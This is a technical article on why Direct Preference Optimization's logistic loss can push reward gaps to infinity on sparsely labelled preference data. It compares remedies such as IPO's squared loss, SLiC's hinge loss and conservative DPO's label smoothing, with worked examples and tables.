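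An isolated pair is the smallest case. It has only one possible split, and a single label supplies a win in only one direction.

A ranking fails the condition at every level. If a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, then a never loses to the other two, and neither a nor b ever loses to c, so all three gaps diverge. They still diverge without the label for a over c. Fisch and colleagues use such a chain and note that DPO sends the score of the response that never wins to minus infinity.

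A response that sometimes wins can also lose all its probability. Suppose a and b have beaten each other once, c and d have beaten each other once, and a has beaten c once. Every response has at least one win and one loss, but neither a nor b has ever lost to c or d. The best gap is zero within each pair, but the single label on the comparison of a and c makes it infinite between the two pairs.

Ford's condition also explains why DPO does not diverge on the cycle in Azar and colleagues' dataset D2, where a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each response beats one of the others and loses to the other, so however the three are split into two groups, each group has a win over the other. The best scores are therefore finite, and they are equal, although every observed preference is 0 or 1. Because −log σ is convex and the three gaps average zero, the average loss is at least log 2, and it equals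 log 2 only when every gap is zero.

Single labels are more likely to give finite scores when more responses are compared with one another. If annotators are indifferent and label every pair in a group once, all patterns of wins are equally likely, so the chance of finite scores is the share of patterns that meet Ford's condition. That share is 25 per cent with three responses (2 of 8 patterns), 38 per cent with four, 68 per cent with six and 88 per cent with eight. Clearer preferences make finite scores less likely. With three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the chance falls to 13 per cent. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* cites a 1999 theorem by Simons and Yao that, when every pair is compared, finite scores are likely if there are enough comparisons and the items' strengths do not differ too much.

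One label per pair therefore guarantees divergence for isolated pairs, but not for pairs that share responses. Finite scores can still be inaccurate. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the labels form a cycle, the best and worst responses get the same score. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the counts of wins and losses so that finite scores exist even when the labels fail Ford's condition.

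### Pairs that share parameters

Ford's condition applies when each response has its own score. When responses share parameters, the matching condition comes from logistic regression. Suppose log π(y) is a weighted sum of numerical features φ(y) of the response, plus a normalizing constant. The log-ratio gap of a pair is then a weighted sum of the differences x = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l), where the weights are the changes training has made to the feature weights. Minimizing DPO's loss is therefore logistic regression on these differences.

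Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that logistic regression has finite estimates only if the data overlap, meaning that they are neither completely nor quasi-completely separated. The data are completely separated if training could change the weights in some direction b for which b · x is positive for every pair. Moving the weights along b widens every gap, so the loss keeps falling. If b · x is positive for some pairs and zero for the rest, the separation is quasi-complete, and the loss still keeps falling. In an example from *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015), an age of 25 divides the two outcomes perfectly, and the separation becomes quasi-complete when two observations lie exactly at 25. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states the overlap condition as a requirement that every direction classify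 at least one data point correctly and at least one incorrectly.

Butler and Whelan apply these definitions to paired comparisons. If one chain of wins leads from i to j and another leads back, the fitted probability that i beats j is strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from i to j, the fitted probability is 1. If no chain leads either way, as with two responses from different isolated pairs, the data do not determine the probability.

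Under quasi-complete separation, an average training loss well above zero doesn't rule out an infinite best gap on some of the pairs. For example, if a fourth response, d, is added to the cycle of a, b and c and loses once to a, the first three scores stay equal while the score of d goes to minus infinity. The total loss on the four labels approaches 3 · log 2, or about 2.08, and can go no lower.

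The condition also makes the remark about billions of parameters precise. If a linear model has at least as many parameters as there are pairs, and the differences x are linearly independent, then some b satisfies b · x = 1 for every pair, so the data are completely separated however the pairs are labelled. Separation may still occur with somewhat fewer parameters than pairs. According to *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression* (2023), Candès and Sur proved that when the number of parameters is a fixed fraction of the number of samples, finite estimates exist only in a narrow range of cases, given certain assumptions about the features. A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, so these results do not apply to it directly. But if some way of changing the weights can widen all the gaps without limit, DPO's loss has no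 finite optimum either.

Disagreement about the same pair prevents separation, however many parameters the model has. If one annotator prefers the first response and another prefers the second, the data contain both x and −x. No direction has a positive product with both, so a separating direction must leave that pair's gap unchanged. At p* = 0.8, annotators disagree on 32 per cent of pairs when each pair has two labels, and on 89 per cent when each has ten.

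## Examples that separate the two causes

An isolated pair has only one gap to fit, so the loss and the labels are easy to change separately. The table gives the reward gap Δ that minimizes each of five losses on three sets of labels. Two of the losses come from choice models that are new here. In the random-error model, annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes but record the opposite choice 10 per cent of the time. In the uniform-noise model, annotators misjudge the difference in reward by a random amount, spread evenly between −c and c.

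| Loss | Eight of ten labels favour the first response | One label | Unlimited labels, all for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1.39 | no finite gap | no finite gap |
| Probit | 0.84 | no finite gap | no finite gap |
| Logistic with 10 per cent random errors | 1.95 | no finite gap | no finite gap |
| Uniform noise up to c | 0.6c | any gap from c upwards | any gap from c upwards |
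| Squared (IPO) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither the logistic loss nor the single label is enough by itself to make the gap diverge. The logistic loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap when two of ten annotators dissent, and the squared loss does so even when the pair has only one label.

One label and unlimited unanimous labels give the same result under every loss, because the average loss over labels depends only on the share of labels that favour each response. The preferred response's share is 1 in both cases.

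### When annotators never disagree

Labelling each pair once cannot explain why DPO overfits when p* = 1, the case Azar and colleagues began with, because any further labels would match the first.

Strictly, the exception applies only when p* is exactly 1, but extra labels are also not a practical cure when nearly everyone agrees, as they will if one response adds up a column of figures correctly and the other gets it wrong. At p* = 0.999, the best gap is finite, at 6.9. But at β = 0.1 this means a log-ratio gap of 69, and it would take about 700 labels to have an even chance of seeing one dissenter.

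### When annotators are indifferent

In an appendix experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO overfits even though the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Annotators are indifferent between all 1,000 responses, so every true preference probability p* is 0.5 and equal rewards fit the preferences exactly. The reference policy and the best policy are both uniform. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons drawn at random.

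DPO concentrated the policy on a few responses that had only won, and pushed the probabilities of responses that had only lost down to numerical zero. At low β, IPO's policy was also far from uniform. Raising β brought IPO's policy back to nearly uniform but had little effect on DPO's.

A second version used 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons increased, but IPO needed far fewer.

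More data therefore stopped DPO from overfitting, but mostly not by adding labels to pairs that already had one. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, so even with 1,000 random comparisons, about 90 per cent of the compared pairs have just one label. The extra data instead raises the average number of comparisons per response from 2 to 20. With 20, the chance that some response has no win or no loss is below 1 per cent, and Ford's condition for finite scores almost always holds. When pairs share responses, "too few comparisons per response" describes the problem better than "one label per pair".

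### Does every likelihood diverge?

Maximum likelihood does not always diverge on one label, because a link function can stop rising at a finite gap. The link function of the uniform-noise model does so:

F(Δ) = (Δ + c)/(2c) for Δ between −c and c,

with F = 0 below that range and F = 1 above it. At c = 1, the loss on one label is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.288 at a gap of 0.5, and exactly 0 at a gap of 1. A gap of 200 does no better than a gap of 1. Gradient training that starts from zero stops once it passes c, because the loss is flat from there on.

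Azar and colleagues are therefore right that the choice model matters, but the relevant feature is whether the link function reaches its upper limit at a finite gap, which the logistic and probit functions do not.

Uniform noise has a serious drawback as a model of annotators. Once a gap reaches c, the model gives any dissenting label zero probability, so a single dissenter makes the loss infinite. When c = 0.5, the smallest gap that best fits the labels is the same as under the squared loss, 0.3 if eight in ten labels agree and 0.5 if all of them do.

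Allowing for random errors looks like another way out, since a label might then be a mistake. The link function becomes

F(Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ),

where ε is the chance that an annotator records the opposite choice. With ε = 0.1, the loss on one label is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.379 at a gap of 1 and 0.111 at a gap of 5. It keeps falling towards −log 0.9, about 0.105, without reaching it. The likeliest account of a single label is still that the first response is infinitely better and the annotator made no mistake.

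With more labels per pair, the random-error model diverges more readily than the plain Bradley–Terry model. Its probabilities never reach 0.9, so the best gap is infinite when nine labels in ten favour the first response, whereas the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.20. At eight in ten, the random-error model gives a gap of 1.95 instead of 1.39 because it treats some dissenting labels as mistakes.

### What divergence requires

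For the logistic and probit losses, the gap of a compared pair diverges only if three conditions hold. First, the target (the observed preference in the empirical loss, or the true preference in the population loss) must be 0 or 1. Second, the loss for that target must have its minimum at infinity. Third, the policy must be able to widen the gap without limit, and without increasing the loss elsewhere by more than it reduces the loss on this pair. Under the random-error model, the target need only be at least 1 − ε or at most ε.

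One dissenting label violates the condition on the target, and a squared loss violates the condition on the loss. The cycle of three responses violates the condition on the policy, because its three gaps must add up to zero. A cap on the scores also violates it. Wills and colleagues limit every score to between −B and B in part of their analysis, so no gap can exceed 2B. If B is 2, the gap of an isolated pair with one label stops growing at 4, where the implied preference probability is 0.98.

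Whether the labels or the loss causes the overfitting depends on the pair. With p* = 0.8 and one label, either enough extra labels or a different loss would make the best gap finite, so both explanations are plausible. With p* = 1, only a different loss would make it finite.

### A wrong choice model with finite gaps

The Bradley–Terry model can still distort a policy without making any gap infinite. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, each 73 per cent of the time, although the model requires 88 per cent for a against c. With unlimited labels on every pair, the best gaps are finite, yet they depend on which pairs the annotators see:

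- If nearly all comparisons are between a and b, the gap between a and b is 1.00.
- If the three pairs appear equally often, it is 0.68.
- If nearly all comparisons are between a and c, it is 0.50, with b halfway between the other two.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO's population optimum is the same under every way of sampling responses if and only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. At the optimum, the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for each response must equal its true average win rate. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the true rewards meet this condition under any sampling. To prove the converse, suppose almost all comparisons fall on a single pair. The fitted gap between the pair's scores must then reproduce that pair's preference. An optimum that never changes with the sampling must therefore reproduce every pair's preference, which is possible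 only if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

This proof gives every response its own score. When responses share parameters, how often each pair is sampled can matter even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two pairs have true reward gaps of 1 and 3, but the policy must give both the same gap. If the pairs appear equally often, the best shared gap is 1.67. If the pair with the smaller gap supplies nine in ten comparisons, it is 1.12. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies DPO under Bradley–Terry preferences, using a population loss built from the number of comparisons of each pair. Wills and colleagues attribute the error there to a policy class too restricted to represent the annotators' rewards.

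Some criticism of the Bradley–Terry model is about problems caused by scarce data. The model can represent an even split between annotators, because equal rewards give a preference of exactly 0.5. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless states that the model cannot perfectly capture pairs on which annotators split about evenly. In the paper's example, annotators are indifferent between y₂ and y₃, but most of the data compares y₁ with y₂, so the reward of y₃ is estimated wrongly. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with rare comparisons even when the choice model was correct. Nath and colleagues also found that the two responses have equal scores in about 17 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs. If such a pair has only one preference label, its observed preference is 0 or 1 although the scores are equal.

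Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. For any three responses, they add the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is a difference of two rewards, so the rewards cancel and the sum is zero. In the example with a, b and c, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If c instead beat a 73 per cent of the time, the preferences would form a cycle and the sum would be 3. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

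If the scores are otherwise unrestricted, the Bradley–Terry model's misfit raises the lowest achievable population loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. When each draw picks a, b or c with equal probability, 6 of the 27 possible triples contain three different responses, so the triangle-curl is 6/27 and the bound is 0.009. The actual increase is 0.007, on a loss of about 0.62, and the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly.

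Their finite-sample theorem adds separate terms for the network's limited capacity and for estimation error. A larger network can shrink the capacity term and more data can shrink the estimation terms, but neither affects the triangle-curl. In the same example, with scores limited to between −1 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, one of the estimation terms is 0.058 at 10,000 comparisons and falls to 0.009 at about 390,000. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which error is larger in practice.

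These theorems do not cover divergence either. They assume that the log-odds are finite, which excludes true preferences of 0 and 1, and Wills and colleagues leave those cases to future work. The finite-sample theorem also caps the scores.

### The experiment with four responses

Azar and colleagues also report an experiment in which DPO and IPO identify different responses as best. Each entry in the table is the chance that the response in that row beats the response in that column. The average in the last column includes the 0.5 for a response against itself.

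| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |

The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences badly, because y₁ usually beats y₂, y₂ usually beats y₃, and y₃ usually beats y₁. Azar and colleagues found that, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO chose y₄, which beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time, while DPO chose y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99.

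On the printed preferences, with uniform sampling, both losses should rank y₄ first. IPO ranks responses by average win rate. DPO gives the same order because its rewards must reproduce each response's average win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the reward. Solving DPO's conditions numerically gives y₄ a reward 0.85 above that of y₁, 1.11 above that of y₃ and 1.37 above that of y₂. At β = 0.1, the policy would produce y₄ more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

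The explanation based on the 0.99 does not work either. Even if y₁ beat y₂ every time, its average win rate would be only 0.50. The ΨPO formula, which averages log-odds instead, does not describe DPO's optimum for these preferences, but it would also put y₄ first, at 0.82 against 0.60 for y₁. Under this formula, y₁ would overtake y₄ only if it beat y₂ more than 99.6 per cent of the time.

A second reported result conflicts with the population loss. Azar and colleagues write that DPO fails to stay near the reference policy as regularization gets stronger. But the population optimum gives y₄ a probability of 0.50 at β = 1 and 0.27 at β = 10, close to the uniform 0.25.

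The set-up might account for the mismatch, but the paper gives no dataset size or rule for choosing pairs in this experiment. Several simple explanations fail:

- **Skewed sampling of responses.** If both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, each loss ranks responses by their average win rate against that distribution. For y₁ to come first, y₂ would have to make up more than 51 per cent of the draws, and IPO would then choose y₁ too.
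- **Chance in the labels.** If every pair has the same number of labels, both losses rank responses by their number of wins, so an unlucky sample would mislead both.
- **Stopping early.** Starting from the uniform policy, the average gradient already raises y₄ and slightly lowers y₁.

DPO and IPO could rank the responses differently if some pairs were compared more often than others. Suppose that for every 30 comparisons of y₂ with y₃, there are 8 of y₁ with y₂, 3 of y₁ with y₃, 3 of y₂ with y₄, and none of the other two pairs. DPO's population loss then puts y₁ ahead of y₄ and IPO's reverses that order, both by narrow margins. Small samples could also explain why β had so little effect on DPO, since some responses may never have lost a comparison. The table may also contain a misprint, given the discrepancy in dataset D3.

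Without the dataset, the experiment is not good evidence that a Bradley–Terry misfit made DPO choose the wrong response. But the printed preferences are enough to work out how the misfit changes DPO's population optimum under uniform sampling. The fitted scores give y₁ a 63 per cent chance of beating y₂, when the true figure is 99 per cent. If this pair were fitted alone, the optimal reward gap would be 4.60. Here it is 0.52, so the misfit makes the gap much smaller, not infinite.

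## Fixes that replace the logistic loss

The hinge loss of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), like IPO's squared loss, reaches its minimum at a finite gap even when a pair has only one label. However, a single label doesn't show how strongly annotators in general prefer one response to the other.

### From win rates to a squared loss

In IPO's ideal policy, the log-ratio gap between two responses y and y′ is (g(y) − g(y′))/β, where g(y) is the average chance that y beats a response from the comparison policy μ. Azar and colleagues use a squared loss to measure how far a policy is from meeting this condition:

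E[(h(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′))/β)²],

where y and y′ are independent draws from μ. Estimating g directly would take many comparisons for every response. Azar and colleagues instead replace the difference in g with a single label I, which is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 otherwise:

E[(h(y, y′) − I/β)²].

For any one pair this looks wrong, because the average of I is the chance that y beats y′, not g(y) − g(y′). The replacement works only on average over pairs. To see why, write s(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h = s(y) − s(y′). Apart from constants, the two losses can differ only in the average of h times its target:

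- With the label, the average of s(y)·I is the average of s(y)·g(y), and the average of s(y′)·I is the average of s(y′)·(1 − g(y′)). Subtracting gives E[(2g(y) − 1)·s(y)].
- With the win rates, the average of (s(y) − s(y′))·(g(y) − g(y′)) is 2E[s·g] − 2E[s]·E[g]. Since g averages 1/2, this is also E[(2g(y) − 1)·s(y)].

The two losses therefore have the same minimum. The proof requires both responses to come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a dataset that always pairs one model's response with another's.

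Each label supplies two terms, one for y_w against y_l with I = 1 and one for y_l against y_w with I = 0. Their average is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

Dropping the constant leaves IPO's loss, (h − 1/(2β))². Training moves each labelled pair's log-ratio gap, h, towards 1/(2β), which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. If the gap is already wider than that, training narrows it, which DPO's loss on a single label never does.

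Papers differ in how they scale β. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) writes the loss as (βh − 0.5)², which keeps the target at 1/(2β). *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes it as (βh − 1)², which doubles the target to 1/β.

### The strength of a preference

When a share p̂ of the labels on an isolated pair favours the first response, IPO's average loss is

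p̂ · (h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p̂) · (h + 1/(2β))²,

and its minimum is at h = (p̂ − 1/2)/β. With one label, p̂ is 1 and the target is 1/(2β) again.

Suppose a single annotator chose the first response in each of two isolated pairs, one with p* = 0.51 and one with p* = 0.99. At β = 0.1, IPO gives both pairs a gap of 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. With unlimited labels the gaps would be 0.1 and 4.9, so the single label gives nearly the right gap for the pair with p* = 0.99 but one 50 times too large for the pair with p* = 0.51. In that pair, an annotator would choose the other response 49 per cent of the time, and IPO would then move the policy just as far in the wrong direction.

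IPO's gap has the correct value, (p* − 1/2)/β, when averaged over the labels that might have been drawn. But a dataset with one label per pair contains only one of those draws, so IPO does not recover the strength of the preference. It does limit how far an unlucky label can move the policy.

### When other comparisons supply the strength

Overlapping comparisons can do this averaging. Suppose annotators compare each of n responses once with every other, and shift the scores s so that they add up to zero. Setting the slope of IPO's loss to zero for a response with W wins and L losses gives

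s = (W − L)/(2βn).

Suppose each pair among 101 responses is labelled once, and one response has a 60 per cent chance of beating each of the others. It wins about 60 of its 100 comparisons, so its score is about 0.10/β, with a standard error of about 0.05/β. Those 100 comparisons give a fair estimate of its average win rate, even though no pair has a second label. For an isolated pair, the gap between the two scores is always plus or minus 0.5/β.

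The ordered dataset D1, in which a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, is a small case of the same formula. The differences between wins and losses are 2, 0 and −2, so the scores are 1/(3β), 0 and −1/(3β), and each adjacent gap is 1/(3β). With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of a, b and c are:

| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
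| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The gap between a and c is 2/(3β), wider than the 1/(2β) of an isolated pair, because the comparisons with b also push a and c apart. If annotators always agreed on this order, IPO's ideal policy would have exactly these gaps. If the true rewards were instead 2, 1 and 0 under the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal adjacent gap would be 0.20/β. The labels in D1 would then occur 47 per cent of the time and would overstate that gap by about 60 per cent, because three comparisons are too few to average out much of the noise.

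Shared parameters can also pool labels. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with one short answer, one long answer and one label, and the model can learn only a single gap between short and long answers. IPO sets this gap to (p̄ − 1/2)/β, where p̄ is the share of labels that mark the short answer as preferred. At β = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 if p̄ is 0.51 and 4.9 if p̄ is 0.99. But the model recovers only an average, so if half the pairs had p* = 0.51 and half had p* = 0.99, all of them would get a gap of about 2.5. Pooling also helps DPO, whose best shared gap is finite if at least one of the 10,000 labels differs from the rest.

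A model that can fit each pair separately does not need to pool information across pairs. The linear model that can separate any set of labels can also give every pair a gap of exactly 1/(2β). This makes IPO's loss zero, and the model then treats all the pairs as equally clear-cut.

### The hinge loss

*Cal-DPO* (2024) writes SLiC's loss as max(0, 1 − βh). For a single label, this loss falls linearly until the reward gap Δ reaches 1 and is zero beyond that. In the terms of *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), the hinge is one-sided. It stops widening the gap once Δ reaches 1 but, unlike a two-sided quadratic loss, does not shrink a gap that is already larger.

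Under the hinge loss, repeated labels on an isolated pair can correct the direction of the gap but, unlike under IPO, cannot make its size reflect the strength of the preference. If a fraction p̂ of the labels favour the first response, the average loss for gaps Δ between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p̂ − 1)Δ, which falls steadily as the gap grows when p̂ > 1/2. Above 1, only dissenting labels contribute, and their loss rises with the gap. The best gap is therefore 1 whether 60 or 99 of 100 annotators chose the first response.

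Tang and colleagues place both losses in a family that also includes three losses from older work on classification. The table gives each loss's best reward gap on an isolated pair, using Azar and colleagues' scaling for IPO.

| Loss on one label | One label | 60 of 100 labels for the first response | 99 of 100 labels for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | no finite gap | 0.41 | 4.60 |
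| Exponential, e^(−Δ) | no finite gap | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Savage, 1/(1 + e^Δ)² | no finite gap | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Hinge (SLiC), max(0, 1 − Δ) | any gap from 1 upwards | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − Δ)² | any gap from 1 upwards | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Squared (IPO), (Δ − 1/2)² | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Tang and colleagues repeated the D1 experiment with all six losses. At β = 1, the policies trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses put all their probability on *a*, while the other three losses kept the policy closer to the reference.

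Tang and colleagues derive the whole family of losses without assuming any structure in the preferences, yet half of the losses diverge. Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption therefore does not by itself prevent divergence, although *Cal-DPO* counts it as a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC. IPO avoids divergence because it squares the distance between Δ and a finite target. The Savage loss also squares a difference, but between σ(Δ) and a label of 1, which σ(Δ) approaches only as Δ grows without bound.

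The smooth losses in the family behave alike at the start of training, when the reward gap is near zero. Tang and colleagues approximate each loss in that region with a squared loss. The approximation to the logistic loss has its minimum at a reward gap of 2, four times IPO's 0.5. DPO therefore restrains the policy less than IPO does at the same β, even before divergence matters, so using the same β for both does not regularize them equally.

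The original version of the hinge loss does not contain the reference policy. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies the margin to log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and keeps the model near its starting point with a separate term that rewards it for giving high probability to a good answer. The paper sets the margin to 1, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of y_w. If the starting model already gives y_w those odds, the hinge loss for the pair is zero. If y_l starts out 100 times as probable as y_w, the log-ratio gap has to reach 5.6 before the loss is zero.

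When the researchers trained directly on human-labelled pairs, this loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspected this was because the model was training on responses written by other models. A margin on the gap was not enough by itself to make the policy stable.

### Moving between the reference policy and the data

Raising β should bring the policy closer to the reference, and lowering it should bring the policy closer to the preferences. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) turns this into two criteria. Both require the optimal policy to approach the reference policy as β grows. As β shrinks, the strong criterion requires it to approach a policy π* that matches annotators' preferences, meaning that π*(y₁)/(π*(y₁) + π*(y₂)) equals p* for every pair. The weak criterion requires it to approach a policy that always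 gives the most probable response under π*.

They prove that DPO meets the weak criterion if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. IPO meets it without that condition, because average win rates are bounded. They point out that the guarantee for DPO does not cover some public datasets, which have one pair and one label per prompt. On such data, β has no effect on DPO's optimum, whereas IPO's gap of 1/(2β) still grows from zero to infinity as β falls. They attribute β's effect on DPO in practice to constraints such as early stopping.

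Changing the KL penalty does not restore the influence of β. A variant called f-DPO, which allows other measures of distance from the reference policy, keeps the logistic loss but replaces the logarithm of π/π_ref with another increasing function, f′. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that f′ must go to minus infinity as its argument goes to zero. Sending the probability of y_l to zero therefore brings the loss to zero, whatever the reference policy or β. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, f′(u) is log[2u/(1 + u)], which never exceeds log 2. Raising the probability of y_w then widens the gap by only a limited amount, but lowering the probability of y_l still widens it without limit.

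Both papers include an experiment with three responses, like D1 but with preferences strictly between 0 and 1. The target policy π* gives the responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the best response beats the second 67 per cent of the time and the third 86 per cent. DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the best response at β = 0.00001 and stayed at the reference policy at β = 100. On D1, DPO had not stayed near the reference at any value of β. Both experiments use DPO's ordinary loss on three responses, so the contrast supports the view that β becomes ineffective under the logistic loss only when the labels are unanimous.

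### What IPO still fails to do

IPO fails the strong criterion, as does every loss in a broad family that includes DPO, f-DPO and Tang and colleagues' losses. For losses based on the log-ratio gap, this is because the optimal odds for a pair are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^h. As β shrinks, either h stays finite and the optimal odds still depend on the reference policy, or h becomes infinite and the policy becomes deterministic. Neither limit is π* in general. The criterion concerns only the limit, though, and at β = 1 DPO's population optimum is exactly π* if the reference policy is uniform and the Bradley–Terry model holds.

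*Explicit Preference Optimization* includes a related theorem that these losses cannot improve the reference policy on prompts where it is bad while leaving it unchanged where it is good. Suppose p* is 0.8 on two prompts, and the reference policy's odds for the better response are 4:1 on one and 1:4 on the other. With unlimited labels, IPO multiplies both odds by the same factor, e^(0.3/β). Raising the bad prompt's odds to 4:1 takes a factor of 16, which requires a β of about 0.11 and also raises the good prompt's odds from 4:1 to 64:1. DPO does the same at β = 0.5. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Under the RLHF objective, the reference policy is a starting point to be reweighted by reward, not an answer that may already be correct.

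Hu and colleagues also warn that IPO can make training unstable. The slope of a squared loss grows with the distance from its target, and a small β puts the target far away. At β = 0.01, the target gap is 50 and the initial slope with respect to h is 100 times as large as at β = 1.

One proposed alternative is a squared loss on probabilities. It trains π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) towards λ · p_ref + (1 − λ), where p_ref is the same ratio under the reference policy and λ sets the weight on that policy. Averaged over labels, the target is λ · p_ref + (1 − λ) · p*, so a reference policy that already matches p* stays unchanged. This guarantee also fails when an isolated pair has only one label. At λ = 0.2, with p_ref and p* both 0.8, the label moves the pair's target to 0.96 if it is favourable and to 0.16 if it is unfavourable.

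### Responses that nobody compared

IPO's optimal policy is unique if the comparisons cover every response that the reference policy can produce. If the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, the population loss is quadratic in the logits. It is flat only in the direction that changes every logit by the same amount, and such a change leaves the policy the same.

Azar and colleagues show in an appendix how IPO can have more than one optimal policy. Their reference policy is uniform over three responses, but μ produces only y₁ and y₂. The loss then fixes only the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂). If p* is 0.8 and β is 0.1, the ratio is 20 to 1. One optimal policy produces y₁ 95 per cent of the time and y₂ 5 per cent. Another produces y₃ 99 per cent of the time and splits the remaining 1 per cent between y₁ and y₂ in the same ratio.

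Gradient training selects one of these policies. If each response has its own logit, the logit of y₃ never changes, and training from the uniform policy ends with probabilities of about 0.79, 0.04 and 0.17 for y₁, y₂ and y₃. A language model has no separate logit for each response, so an update on y₁ and y₂ can also raise or lower the probability of y₃ relative to both.

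## Fixes that soften the labels

Instead of using a squared loss, developers can keep the gap finite by training each pair towards a preference probability below 1. This method still uses the logistic loss and the Bradley–Terry model.

### Conservative DPO

This is label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers. A target of 1 becomes 1 − ε, where ε lies between 0 and 0.5, and DPO's loss on one label becomes

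−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this loss to Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO in 2023. It equals the average DPO loss on a pair where a share 1 − ε of the labels favour the first response, so its minimum is at

Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.1 the best gap is 2.20, the same as if nine of ten annotators had chosen the preferred response. The link function is still σ, and the pair still has only one label.

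β then controls the policy again. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and ε is 0.1, the preferred response ends with a probability of 0.55 at β = 10, 0.90 at β = 1 and practically 1 at β = 0.1.

The ordered dataset D1, in which a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, also has finite scores. By symmetry, the gap between a and b equals the gap between b and c. If we call this gap d, the gap between a and c is 2d. At ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.8, which gives d ≈ 1.63. With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03 at β = 1, and 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 at β = 10. Lowering the three targets from 1 to 0.9 therefore restores β's effect on D1 without changing the choice model.

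Fitting the random-error model to one label still sends the gap Δ to infinity at the same ε, so allowing for mistakes is not enough to bound it. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of an average, (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), and it levels off as the gap grows. Conservative DPO instead averages −log σ(Δ) and −log σ(−Δ) with the same weights, and the second term rises without limit, which keeps the gap finite. Chowdhury and colleagues note that, by Jensen's inequality, the conservative loss is an upper bound on the random-error loss. At Δ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the conservative loss is 0.51 and the random-error loss is 0.11.

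In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) describe training as a continuous process. Under plain DPO, the gap on a pair grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. They prove that any ε above zero gives the gap a finite resting point, and apply this to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. A fixed margin m inside the logistic function does not create a resting point, because −log σ(Δ − m) still falls as Δ grows, whatever m is. Llama 2's developers derived such a margin from graded annotations.

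The same paper finds that randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels also gives DPO a finite optimal gap, again log((1 − ε)/ε). This result averages over the flips, so it requires many labels that affect the same gap. For an isolated pair with one label, a flip only reverses the direction in which the gap diverges.

### The same optimum as IPO

On an isolated pair with one label, IPO's optimal reward gap is 1/2 at every β. Conservative DPO has the same optimum when 1 − ε = σ(1/2), or ε ≈ 0.38. The two losses then set the same odds between the responses, although conservative DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model and Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid it. Other values of ε also match if the two losses use different values of β. For example, conservative DPO at ε = 0.1 has the same optimal log-ratio gap as IPO with a β 4.4 times smaller.

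The gap on singly labelled pairs can therefore be kept finite without giving up the Bradley–Terry model. IPO and conservative DPO both set a finite target for that gap.

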